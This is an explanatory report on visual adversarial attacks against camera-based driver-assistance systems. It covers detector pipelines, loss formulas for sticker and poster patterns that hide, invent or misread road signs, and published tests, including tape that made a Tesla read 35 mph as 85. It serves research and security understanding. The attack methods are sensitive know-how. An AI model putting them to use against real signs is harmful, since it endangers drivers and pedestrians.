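# Visual attacks on camera-based driver-assistance systems and how manufacturers and suppliers respond

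## How a driver-assistance camera works and what it means to fool it

A driver-assistance system is a function in a car that warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible. Many of these systems get their information about the road from cameras behind the windscreen. Software locates lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs in the images, and the car then shows a speed limit on the dashboard, sounds an alarm, slows for a stop sign or keeps to the middle of its lane. The function that detects signs is called traffic sign recognition.

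Since about 2017, security researchers have published ways of making this software err by changing the scene in front of the camera. They have put stickers on signs, projected images, shone lights at lenses and laid patterns on the road. None of these methods requires access to the car's computer. Their effect depends on how much of the driving the car is doing and on several processing steps between the lens and the brakes, most of which exist for reasons unrelated to attacks.

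### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale of driving automation that the car industry uses. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels from 0, no driving automation, to 5, full automation. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both at once. A chart from SAE (2022) gives lane centring or adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and a distance to the car ahead) as examples of Level 1, and both running together as an example of Level 2. The level depends on which features the driver has engaged, so one car can move between Level 1 and Level 2 during a trip.

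At both levels the person in the driver's seat is still driving and must supervise constantly. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that this holds even when the driver's feet are off the pedals. Only systems at Level 3 and above perform the whole driving task while they are on. Automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning do not count as driving automation, because they only intervene briefly or inform the driver, and SAE's chart puts them at Level 0.

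### One stop sign, from the lens to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera's image sensor briefly collects light for each frame, and an image signal processor turns the raw readings into a colour picture. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the documentation for an automated-driving toolkit, also describes an algorithm that adjusts exposure and white balance using statistics from the incoming images. The sign's red paint therefore produces different pixel values at noon and at dusk, and a bright light in view can change the rest of the picture.

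Tesla recorded the clips that train its driving network at 36 frames per second, according to Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 39 cm between frames. If the sign comes into range at 50 m, the approach lasts 3.6 seconds and yields about 130 frames. Fifty metres is a generous figure. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars and started their runs from roughly that distance so that the cars would begin too far away to detect an unaltered sign. A system also does not have to act on every frame. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the loop from perception to control 20 times a second in a driving simulator, which at 50 km/h would mean one update every 69 cm.

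Each frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe its output as a set of bounding boxes, each with a class label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Detectors come in two main designs, and attack researchers usually test both. One-stage detectors, the best known of which is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), are fast because they predict the boxes and their classes in a single pass. Wu and colleagues measured a small YOLO at 66.9 frames per second on an embedded computer. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. They are slower but known for accuracy. Faster R-CNN drops weak proposals before classifying the rest, so it can miss a sign at that step.

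The raw output contains many doubtful candidates, and a confidence threshold removes most of them. Wu and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, a common choice in the research literature. The software then looks for boxes that overlap heavily and keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. A low threshold lets through billboards and tail lights that faintly resemble signs, so the car may brake for nothing, while a high one discards real signs that are distant, dirty or half hidden. An attacker doesn't need to reduce a stop sign's score to zero, because with a threshold of 0.3 the software discards a sign that scores 0.29.

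After detection, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object, predicts where the object will appear next and keeps it on record if the detector misses it for a few frames. Wang and colleagues say trackers usually keep a missed object for at most about three seconds. Many systems also wait for several detections before they act. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the car began its stop only after the detector had found the sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive, because a single detection might be a mistake. Detection and tracking make up most of the perception pipeline, the chain from camera image to the list of objects the car acts on.

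What the car does with the list varies. A speed limit may only produce a symbol on the dashboard, and Wang and colleagues found that the three tested cars that could recognise speed limits displayed a new one only when passing the sign. A stop sign can lead to braking. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, a car with cruise control or automatic steering engaged announces the sign on the touchscreen, marks the stopping point with a red line on the display, and slows to a halt at the line. The feature also uses GPS data and maps, but Tesla says that the maps lack some signs and that the feature "relies heavily" on the forward cameras. Tesla warns that the car does not slow if no red line appears and may slow unexpectedly after a false detection, and the driver remains responsible in either case.

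### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a learned model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988, work on spam filters to 2004, and an effective method against neural networks to 2013. In the classic case the attacker takes an image and searches for a small change that alters the answer:

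minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the original image, δ the change, f the model, t the wrong answer the attacker wants, and D a measure of how far the altered image is from the original. The search for δ is efficient because a neural network is differentiable. Anyone with access to the model's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value moves the output towards t, make a small change in that direction, and repeat. A person looking at the result may see only an ordinary stop sign.

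On a road the attacker cannot edit the image file. The camera takes a new picture each time, and all the attacker controls is some part of the scene, for instance a sticker on the sign. The usual mathematics changes accordingly. Instead of a faint change everywhere, it allows a conspicuous change within a limited area. Wu and colleagues write the attacked image as

x_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

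where P is the patch, A a transformation that places it in the scene, and M a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere; ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. To hide a sign, the attacker then adjusts P to reduce a loss with two parts, one that falls as the detector's confidence in the sign falls, and one that keeps the colours within what a printer can reproduce.

A patch that works in one photograph will usually fail from a moving car, because its appearance to the camera keeps changing. The camera in one of Wu and colleagues' trials had a horizontal field of view of 74.5 degrees. With that field of view, a stop sign 76 cm wide, a common American size, covers about 6 pixels of a 640-pixel-wide image at 50 m, 32 pixels at 10 m and 80 pixels at 4 m, so the early frames don't show any fine pattern. A square patch also turns into a lopsided quadrilateral as the car draws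 alongside, and its colours change with the light and the camera's exposure control. To make a patch more reliable, attackers use a method called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises its average effect over many randomly drawn sizes, positions, backgrounds and lighting conditions. The resulting patch works better, but only within the range of conditions the attackers included.

Wu and colleagues found that a patch's effect can vary with distance and lightness. They attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. Between 20 m and 12 m the patch had no effect on an undefended YOLO detector. It hid the sign or spoiled its detection in 78% of frames between 12 m and 8 m, and in every frame between 8 m and 4 m. Over the last few metres the figure fell to 46%, because the patch's designers had included few such close views. In simulation,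 the attack weakened as the researchers moved the patch's lightness towards that of its surroundings, though at 40 km/h it still caused missed stops at every setting they tried.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by their goal. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting something that is there, such as a stop sign, by pushing the correct score below the detection threshold. The car could then fail to stop. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there by raising a false score above the threshold, which could make the car brake without reason in front of other traffic. A misclassification attack makes the system take one thing for another, such as a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 80, which could make the car drive too fast. It has to lower the correct score and raise a false one while the box stays in place. Wu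 and colleagues also count an attack as successful when the detector finds the sign but puts the box in the wrong place, so some published success rates cover more than the word "hiding" suggests.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box tests measure the worst case, but they are seldom realistic for a production car, because manufacturers do not publish their models and, according to Wang and colleagues, there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. Someone testing a printed sign on a rented car sees only what the dashboard displays, not the model's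 confidence scores.

Attackers usually get around this with a surrogate model, a public detector that they can inspect and that stands in for the unknown one. They design the pattern on the surrogate with white-box methods, then try it on the real target. If the pattern also works there, the attack has transferred. Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to share weaknesses, but it isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues used both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates to improve their chances of fooling whatever design the carmakers had chosen. Attacks can transfer well between public research models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an attack designed on YOLO v5 had an average success rate of 95% against two-stage detectors. A commercial system, however,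 adds tracking, thresholds and display rules that no surrogate contains.

### A wrong frame, a wrong display, a dangerous manoeuvre

Reports of "fooled" cars often fail to distinguish three events that can occur separately. The detector may miss a sign in a camera frame or detect one that isn't there. The system may show the driver a false symbol or no symbol. The car may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as driving past the stop line or braking hard on an open road. An attack success rate of 80% can refer to any of these, but in academic papers it most often refers to the share of frames in which the detector was wrong.

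An error on some frames may not reach the display. If a hiding attack succeeds in 90% of the 130 frames on the approach to the stop sign, the car still detects the sign correctly in about 13 frames, and three may be enough for it to act. Hiding a sign is even harder in cars with what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, which keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An appearing attack is easier, because a few successful frames are enough and the tracker may then fill the gaps. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and their countermeasures, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) include this continuity across frames among the conditions that determine whether an error affects later stages of the system. Another condition is proximity, since a false object leads to braking only if the planning software places it close to the car, now or in the next moments.

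An attack can fool a car's object detection without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but had no effect on the complete driving system, once tracking, planning and control were included. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian with an adversarial patch consistently caused a simulated driving agent to report too many stop signs, but the car did not stop for one in any of ten runs.

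In simulation, a patch that fools the camera can also make the car miss a stop. Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign with an adversarial patch and recorded whether the car stopped before the line, on or slightly beyond it, or not at all. Without the patch, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With it, the undefended car did worse as speed rose, since a faster car collects fewer frames. At 40 km/h it missed more than half of its stops in one setting, and more than 10% even when the researchers had fully matched the patch's lightness to the scene. The simulated car had no driver. On a real road at Level 2, a driver may brake in time, and a map may include the sign that the camera missed, so the simulated failures show the danger if both of those fail.

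## Which driver-assistance systems depend on cameras, and who supplies them

Sensor fusion combines camera data with data from radar, maps or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another source can make up for a camera's mistake only if the car has it and uses it for the function in question. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, but it cannot read the number on a speed limit sign. A car may therefore use both radar and a camera to follow the vehicle ahead but rely on the camera alone to read signs.

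Carmakers publish little about which functions combine camera data with data from other sensors, and even less about whose software interprets the images. Most of the public evidence comes from owner's manuals, service documents and suppliers' reports to investors.

### What American manuals and websites disclose

Wang and colleagues searched the manuals and websites of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence of a windscreen camera that recognises traffic signs for 13 of them: Ford, Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Hyundai, Kia, Jeep, GMC, Ram, Tesla, Mazda, BMW and Volkswagen. They found no such evidence for Chevrolet or Subaru, but that does not mean those brands' cars lack cameras. Subaru's driver assistance uses stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views, and Chevrolet belongs to General Motors, as does GMC. The 13 brands may not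 offer sign recognition on every car they sell.

For 12 of the 13 brands, the manuals and websites mentioned only the camera, and the researchers found no evidence of fusion with other sources. The cars could still use inputs that the manuals omit, since drivers need to know that a dirty windscreen can disable the function but have little use for a list of the software's inputs. Some manuals do mention other inputs, such as Tesla's, which mentions GPS data and maps.

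### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla's cars once had a front radar as well as cameras, but the company moved to a camera-based system it calls Tesla Vision. It dropped the radar from North American Model 3 and Model Y cars starting with May 2021 deliveries, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported at the time. North American Model S and Model X cars followed in mid-February 2022, according to a Tesla support page quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (2022). Motor Authority noted that cars for other markets kept their radar until Tesla decided the time was right to remove it.

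Electrek (2022) reported in October that Tesla was also removing ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects with sound, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. According to the article, Tesla reasons that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same, and that radar data would only "pollute" the system. Until May 2022, Tesla limited its automatic steering to 75 mph (121 km/h) in cars without radar.

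Tesla also switched cars that already had radar over to cameras. Its service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) applies to North American Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. With software version 2022.20.9 or later, the driver-assistance and safety features that had used the radar use the cameras instead. Technicians following the bulletin unplug the radar, cap its cable and change an entry in the car's configuration from "CONTI_ARS410", apparently a sensor made by the German supplier Continental, to "NONE". Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* likewise describes the radar's heater as a non-functional part. Security tests on one of these cars before and after the update would have examined two different systems, although the car looked the same from outside.

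### Mobileye's range

Tesla develops its own camera software, but many carmakers buy theirs. Mobileye, an Israeli company founded in 1999, is one of the main suppliers. Intel bought it in 2017 and returned it to the stock market in 2022. Its EyeQ chips process camera images inside the car. Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American investors for 2025, reports that more than 230 million vehicles have these chips. Mobileye was working with more than 50 carmakers and shipped about 35.7 million systems that year, up from 29 million in 2024. The report also counts about 1,400 vehicle models, with versions for different countries and years counted separately.

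These numbers cover several Mobileye products with different sensors. Base ADAS (advanced driver assistance systems) uses a forward camera and a chip on the windscreen to warn of collisions and lane departures and to show speed limits. Cloud-Enhanced ADAS adds a map to a single camera, with no extra hardware, and the driver may see no sign of the map. Mobileye builds the map from road data it collects from customers' cars, which it estimates number more than 8 million. It says the data covers over 95% of main roads in the United States and Europe.

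SuperVision, the most advanced Mobileye system on the market, uses 11 cameras around the car, a map and optional radar. It allows hands-free driving in some conditions, but the driver must keep watching the road. The Chinese carmaker Geely introduced it in its ZEEKR brand in 2021, and by the end of 2025 Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems to ZEEKR, Polestar and other brands. Another Mobileye product, Surround ADAS, will combine up to six cameras with up to five radars. Mobileye still listed it among future deployments in its report for 2025.

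Mobileye's view of radar differs from Tesla's. For systems that let the driver look away, it plans to have cameras and a separate group of radar and lidar sensors each build their own picture of the surroundings, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. But in its cheaper products, the camera can work alone, and the driver is expected to notice its mistakes.

### Dashcams that warn the driver

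Drivers can also add a warning system to an older car by installing a dashcam that sounds an alarm when the car drifts out of its lane or gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used five such dashcams, from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing, in *PaniCar*, a study of how flashing emergency lights affect object detection. All five warn of lane departure, and all except the HP warn of collisions. The Pelsee, Imagebon and Rexing models also detect vehicles.

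The paper classes these dashcams as Level 1, though warning systems are Level 0 on SAE's scale. Feldman and colleagues recorded video with the dashcams and analysed it with public detectors. Their results therefore show how the cameras' pictures affect detection in general, but not how each dashcam's own software would respond or who wrote it.

### Systems and suppliers

The table lists systems by the date of the evidence, because a carmaker may have changed its hardware or supplier since. The last column shows who confirmed the information.

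| Brand and product | Sensors | Camera software or chip | Confirmation and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: Tesla Vision | Cameras without radar in North American cars, from May 2021 (Model 3, Model Y) or February 2022 (Model S, Model X) | Tesla's own software | Tesla, 2021 to 2023 |
| Many brands: Mobileye Base ADAS | Forward camera | Mobileye software on an EyeQ chip | Mobileye, for 2025, without a list of cars |
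| Many brands: Mobileye Cloud-Enhanced ADAS | Single camera and a map | Mobileye software on an EyeQ chip | Mobileye, for 2025, without a list of cars |
| ZEEKR, Polestar: Mobileye SuperVision | 11 cameras, a map and optional radar | Mobileye software on two EyeQ5 chips | Mobileye, for 2025 |
| Mahindra (India): driver assistance | Mobileye gives no details | Mobileye EyeQ chip | Mobileye, for 2025 |
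| Toyota, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Ford, Nissan, Jeep, GMC, Ram, Mazda, BMW, Volkswagen: traffic sign recognition | Windscreen camera; most manuals and websites mention no other source | The survey names no suppliers | Carmakers' manuals or websites, in Wang and colleagues' survey of the leading brands of 2023 |
| HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon, Rexing: dashcams with warnings | The dashcam's own camera | The study names no suppliers | Feldman and colleagues, 2025, for the functions |

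### Who makes, trains and changes the system

Mobileye and STMicroelectronics, a European semiconductor company, together designed the chip that processes camera images in Mobileye's systems. STMicroelectronics manufactures the chips or has a partner do so. Mobileye trained the software that finds speed limit signs in the images. It has collected tens of millions of video clips over decades, and it labels them with automatic tools and thousands of outside annotators.

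Mobileye sells mainly to large parts manufacturers, known as Tier 1 suppliers, which build its product into equipment for carmakers. Its Tier 1 customers include Aptiv, Magna, Valeo, ZF and Mobis. This makes the software harder to trace, because the company named on the camera unit may not have trained the detector inside it.

Carmakers partly decide how their cars react. For chips from the EyeQ5 onwards, Mobileye's DXP platform lets carmakers program how their cars respond to traffic signals or give way to other vehicles. They can adjust these responses for different countries, roads or weather. Mobileye keeps control of perception and the basic rules for safe driving. Two brands using the same detector could therefore misread a sign in the same way but respond differently, for instance if one shows a symbol and the other slows down.

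The same division limits what an over-the-air update, a software change sent wirelessly to cars, can fix. Mobileye says that carmakers can update their own part of a DXP system while sensing and perception stay the same. Such an update might make a car brake more gently after a false detection, but the detector would still make the error, and only Mobileye could retrain it. SuperVision supports over-the-air updates, and Mobileye updated its software several times after the ZEEKR launch. For the simpler camera-and-map system, Mobileye says it plans to earn income from wireless upgrades in the future. Older windscreen cameras may therefore keep the detector they had when the car was new.

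Tesla has fewer parties to coordinate because it trains its own networks, decides how the car reacts and sends out the software. This let it switch the Model S from radar to cameras after sale. Owners seldom have any control over these choices, but openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai, is an exception. Its source code is public, so anyone can inspect or modify it, including people looking for ways to fool it. Owners install the software themselves on a separate device that they connect to the car.

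### Why the badge is a poor guide

Mobileye's customers choose its products for particular vehicles, so a contract with a carmaker does not cover every model it sells. The Volkswagen Group, for example, has ordered the second generation of SuperVision for a number of future Porsche and Audi models, but that order does not show what the group's other cars use. Similarly, the Tier 1 supplier Mobis is a Mobileye customer and belongs to the same group as Hyundai and Kia, but this does not show which Hyundai or Kia models contain an EyeQ chip.

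Suppliers can also change between model years. Tesla used Mobileye's technology in the first version of Autopilot, until the two companies parted in 2016. The hardware can change even when the supplier and product name stay the same. Mobileye expects SuperVision to move from the EyeQ5 to the EyeQ6 in cars launched from 2027. Hardware can differ by region too. After May 2021, Tesla built new Model 3s for North America without radar but still included it in those for other markets.

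It is difficult to estimate how many cars a test represents. Wang and colleagues tested four cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. Under their agreement with the manufacturers, they did not disclose which four. They estimated that at most 13.3 million of the 15.6 million vehicles sold in the United States in 2023 had sign recognition, and calculated that the five brands accounted for 33.2% of those. They concluded that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold that year.

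The calculation depends on every Toyota having the same sign recognition as a Camry, and likewise for the other brands. It also includes the fifth brand, which the researchers did not test. If that brand was Toyota, by far the largest of the five, excluding it would leave a share of about 19% by the same method. The test results are another reason for caution, since one car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both. Results from a tested car are good evidence about that model and year, but applying them to the rest of the brand is a guess until someone establishes that the other models run the same software.

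### Speed limits in the European Union

EU law requires new vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which includes some form of speed limit recognition. The requirement took effect for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2024 (TimesLIVE, *Anti-speeding device now mandatory for new cars in the EU*, 2022). Cars already on the road are exempt (European Commission, *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*).

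The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance. The car must show the driver the speed limit it has identified, and it must either warn a driver who exceeds the limit or try to keep the car within it. If the car cannot determine the limit and shows an assumed one, it must put a question mark next to the number. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. The car must display a failure warning if a sensor is blocked, unless the cause is temporary, such as sun glare.

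The regulation allows a car to identify speed limits through "direct visual observation of road signs or other effective methods", and it explicitly mentions electronic map data. It would be hard to meet the requirement with a map alone, because the car must also recognise temporary limits and electronic signs whose numbers change. A camera can read these signs directly, but a map would first have to be updated. The car has two seconds after passing a sign to determine the new limit, or 28 metres at 50 km/h.

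The regulation does not require carmakers to back up the camera with a map, and a car that relies on the camera alone has no stored speed limit to compare with a suspicious sign. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objected to the lack of a map requirement in *July 6th 2022* (2022). In August 2023, Electronic Design's *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* (2023) described a speed-assistance system from Mobileye that works without a map.

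Further requirements are likely to put more cameras on the road. Since 7 July 2026, the EU has also required new cars and vans to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. Mobileye expects regulations and safety ratings worldwide to substantially increase the share of new cars with basic driver assistance, and it intends to meet that demand with a camera-only product.

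The EU's speed assistance test uses signs of standard size, design and position, with no significant damage, including vandalism, that affects their appearance. A carmaker can pass the test without showing how its system responds to a sign that someone has altered.

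## Altered and counterfeit road signs

A printed pattern can make sign recognition software miss a real sign, misread it or report a sign that does not exist. An attacker needs only cheap materials, either stickers for an existing sign or a poster that covers or imitates one. Finding a pattern that keeps working as a car approaches is much harder, and most research since 2017 has addressed that problem.

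### How researchers design a pattern

The designer of the pattern first chooses a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the car's closed software. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared six detectors on photographs of Chinese traffic signs and chose YOLO v5, the most accurate. The designer then defines a loss, a number that measures how far the pattern is from having the intended effect, and a computer adjusts the pattern step by step to reduce that number.

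Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote out a full objective for stickers on stop signs. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

minimise over δ: λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS(δ) + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), t ) ]

δ is the pattern, and M is the mask that confines it to the stickers, so M · δ is the part that ends up on the sign. The double bars denote the size of the change, p sets how that size is measured, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A large λ gives a faint pattern, which people are less likely to notice but a camera is also less likely to pick up.

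The last term favors patterns that make the surrogate, f, give t, the wrong answer the attacker wants. J is a penalty that shrinks as the surrogate's answer approaches t. Each xᵢ is one picture of the sign, from a collection in which distance, angle and lighting vary, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture. E averages the penalty over the whole collection, as in the Expectation over Transformation method. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as artificially altered ones, because simulated changes can miss physical effects.

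NPS, the non-printability score, keeps the colours within a printer's range:

NPS(δ) = Σ_c Π_q |c − q|

Here c is a colour in the pattern, q is a colour the printer can reproduce, and |c − q| is the difference between them. If c exactly matches a printable colour, one of the differences is zero, so the product is zero and c adds nothing to the loss.

This objective suits a classifier, a model that only names the object in a cropped picture. A detector also estimates whether there is an object at all, and YOLO v5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes for a single image of 640 by 640 pixels. Jia and colleagues therefore kept only boxes that overlapped the sign, and they replaced J with a different penalty for each kind of attack. If P is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object and Vₜ its confidence that the object belongs to class t, the core of each penalty is:

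- hiding attack: 1 / (1 − P)
- appearing attack: 1 / (P · Vₜ)
- misclassification attack: 1 / P + 1 / Vₜ, plus a penalty on competing classes

The hiding penalty is 10 when P is 0.9 and 1.25 when P is 0.2, so reducing it lowers P and pushes the sign out of the detector's results. The appearing penalty is small only if both P and Vₜ are high. A misclassification pattern must keep P high while replacing one class with another. Jia and colleagues also penalised visible differences from the original sign in the hiding and misclassification attacks, but not in the appearing attack, which starts from a blank image and has no original to resemble.

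### From cropped photographs to whole scenes

Early results did not settle whether adversarial patterns on road signs threatened cars. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers altered pictures of stop signs with three existing methods, printed them and photographed the prints from several distances. Most of the prints no longer fooled a YOLO detector, and the attacks failed more often as distance increased.

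Eykholt and colleagues published their method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), in the same month. They tried to make two classifiers, which they had trained themselves, mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet (12 m) away. The first classifier labeled the stop sign a speed limit in all 15 photographs when a faint pattern was printed over the whole sign. Black and white stickers arranged like abstract art also succeeded in all 15, and stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded in 10. Some of the margins were narrow. In one photograph of the abstract stickers, the classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 39% and the stop sign 30%.

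Eykholt and colleagues also drove towards the signs at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), filming with a smartphone from about 250 feet (76 m) away and analysing every tenth frame. The abstract stickers caused the intended error in 84.8% of those frames with one classifier and 87.5% with the other. They did not test any production car's software. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so the classifiers did not have to find it. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% and 60%.

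A detector has to find a sign in the full image rather than work from a cropped picture of it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the RP2 signs failed against YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that a detector's bounding boxes are never placed very accurately, so a pattern has to survive shifts of the box as well as changes in size, angle and light. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker attack to detectors. One version hid a real stop sign, and another made a detector report a stop sign where there was none. Wang and colleagues give 63.5% as the published success rate of the hiding version and reached 60.5% when they rebuilt it. They list no test of it on a commercial system before their own.

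An attacker may not need to touch a real sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) described advertisements and logos that classifiers mistook for traffic signs. The researchers printed them, drove past with a camera to simulate what a car would record, and reported success rates above 95%. Such a poster could hang on private property or on the back of a lorry. It carries no written command, unlike signs aimed at models that understand text.

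### A pattern inside a pattern

A poster covers only a few pixels when it is far away and a large part of the picture when it is near, so Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, nested one pattern inside another. YOLO v3 searches for objects at three scales and reports anything it finds at any of them. The part that searches for small objects is the easiest to fool because it has the fewest pixels to work with. The whole poster is small enough to affect this part from far away, but only its centre is small enough close up. Zhao and colleagues therefore optimised the entire poster in images where it appeared small and only its centre where it appeared large.

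The researchers noticed that a detector is more likely to recognise a stop sign in a plausible setting, such as on a pole beside a road, so they optimised their hiding stickers against realistic backgrounds collected with a search engine. They also changed the loss so that the stickers would disturb the detector's internal layers as well as its final output. They kept the colours pale because printers reproduce strongly saturated colours less faithfully.

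Zhao and colleagues printed the appearing pattern as a poster 60 cm square and filmed both kinds of attack with smartphones from up to 25 m away. On a cloudy day, the poster passed for a stop sign in more than 98% of frames between 5 and 10 m, at every angle they tried. In sunshine, its success rate fell rapidly beyond 15 m. The hiding stickers worked better from farther away, succeeding in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 m and 70% between 10 and 15 m. They also worked better from the side than from straight ahead, where they succeeded in an average of 60% of frames.

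A 60% success rate per frame is too low to hide a sign from a car that keeps it in memory. At 36 frames per second and 50 km/h, a car records about 52 frames as it approaches from 25 m to 5 m. If the attack fails in 40% of them, the detector still finds the sign in about 21 frames. Zhao and colleagues ran public detectors on their videos, and Wang and colleagues again list no test on a commercial system.

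In one test, the nested poster also worked much better on YOLO v3, the model it was designed on, than on other detectors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports results from pasting the original poster into 1,000 digital scenes. It fooled YOLO v3 in 98.6% of them and YOLO v5 in 0.5%, and the average across eight detectors was 17%. Zhao and colleagues had reported much higher success rates on other models, up to 72% outdoors, but they tested a different set of detectors.

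### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. The researchers developed patterns for speed limit signs without access to the car's software and reported that the printed signs consistently fooled the system in real driving. They adapted the method that had produced the malicious advertisements and designed the patterns to be less noticeable on a speed limit sign.

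The best-known test came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers used two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. They put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3, and the camera system read the sign as 85 mph. When the cruise control was set to adopt the detected limit as its target speed, the car began to accelerate towards 85.

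The final version of the attack needed no computed pattern, because the tape only made a 3 look a little more like an 8. Mobileye objected that such a sign could confuse a person too. But a driver would probably question a limit 50 mph above the usual one for that road, whereas the cruise control accepted it. In limited testing, McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake, and Tesla had already stopped fitting Mobileye cameras to its new cars. The result therefore applies to one generation of hardware, although cars with that hardware stayed on the road.

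Jia and colleagues returned to computed patterns and tried to make them work in more conditions. They added blur and low resolution to the simulated changes, to imitate a car's camera, and had the altered signs manufactured to the specifications of real ones. They then recorded more than 1,000 video clips in sunshine, under cloud and at night. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, they tested the signs against their YOLO v5 detector:

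| Attack | Frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a 40 km/h sign | 824 | 96.5% |
| Making a 40 km/h sign register as any other sign | 525 | 90.5% |
| Making a 40 km/h sign register as 60 km/h | 645 | 92.9% |
| Making a meaningless poster register as 5 km/h | 630 | 60.5% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages depending on the sign's position. When Jia and colleagues raised the sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m above the ground, the success rate of the attack that changes 40 to 60 rose from 54% to 96% at distances of 20 to 25 m but fell by 45 percentage points within 10 m. That attack also transferred poorly to other detectors, succeeding in 59% of frames against Faster R-CNN and in none against CenterNet, which has a very different design. The hiding attack succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames on the four other detectors tested. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the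 task, since a hiding pattern only has to remove features, while a pattern that turns 40 into 60 also has to imitate the 60 km/h sign. Hiding can lose this advantage in a car with spatial memorization.

Jia and colleagues also drove an unnamed new 2021 car that recognised only speed limits past two of their signs. The car displayed 40 after passing an unaltered 40 km/h sign, but not after passing the sign designed to go undetected or the one designed to be misread as any other sign. They did not test the poster or the change from 40 to 60 on the car, and they do not say how many runs they made, so the test shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Wang and colleagues later tested hiding stickers on four production cars, basing them on RP2 and the work of Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, and most had no effect.

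### Signs made with image generators

The older patterns look like coloured noise, and a passer-by might report them. Since 2024, researchers have used text-to-image generators to make patterns that look like street art or advertising.

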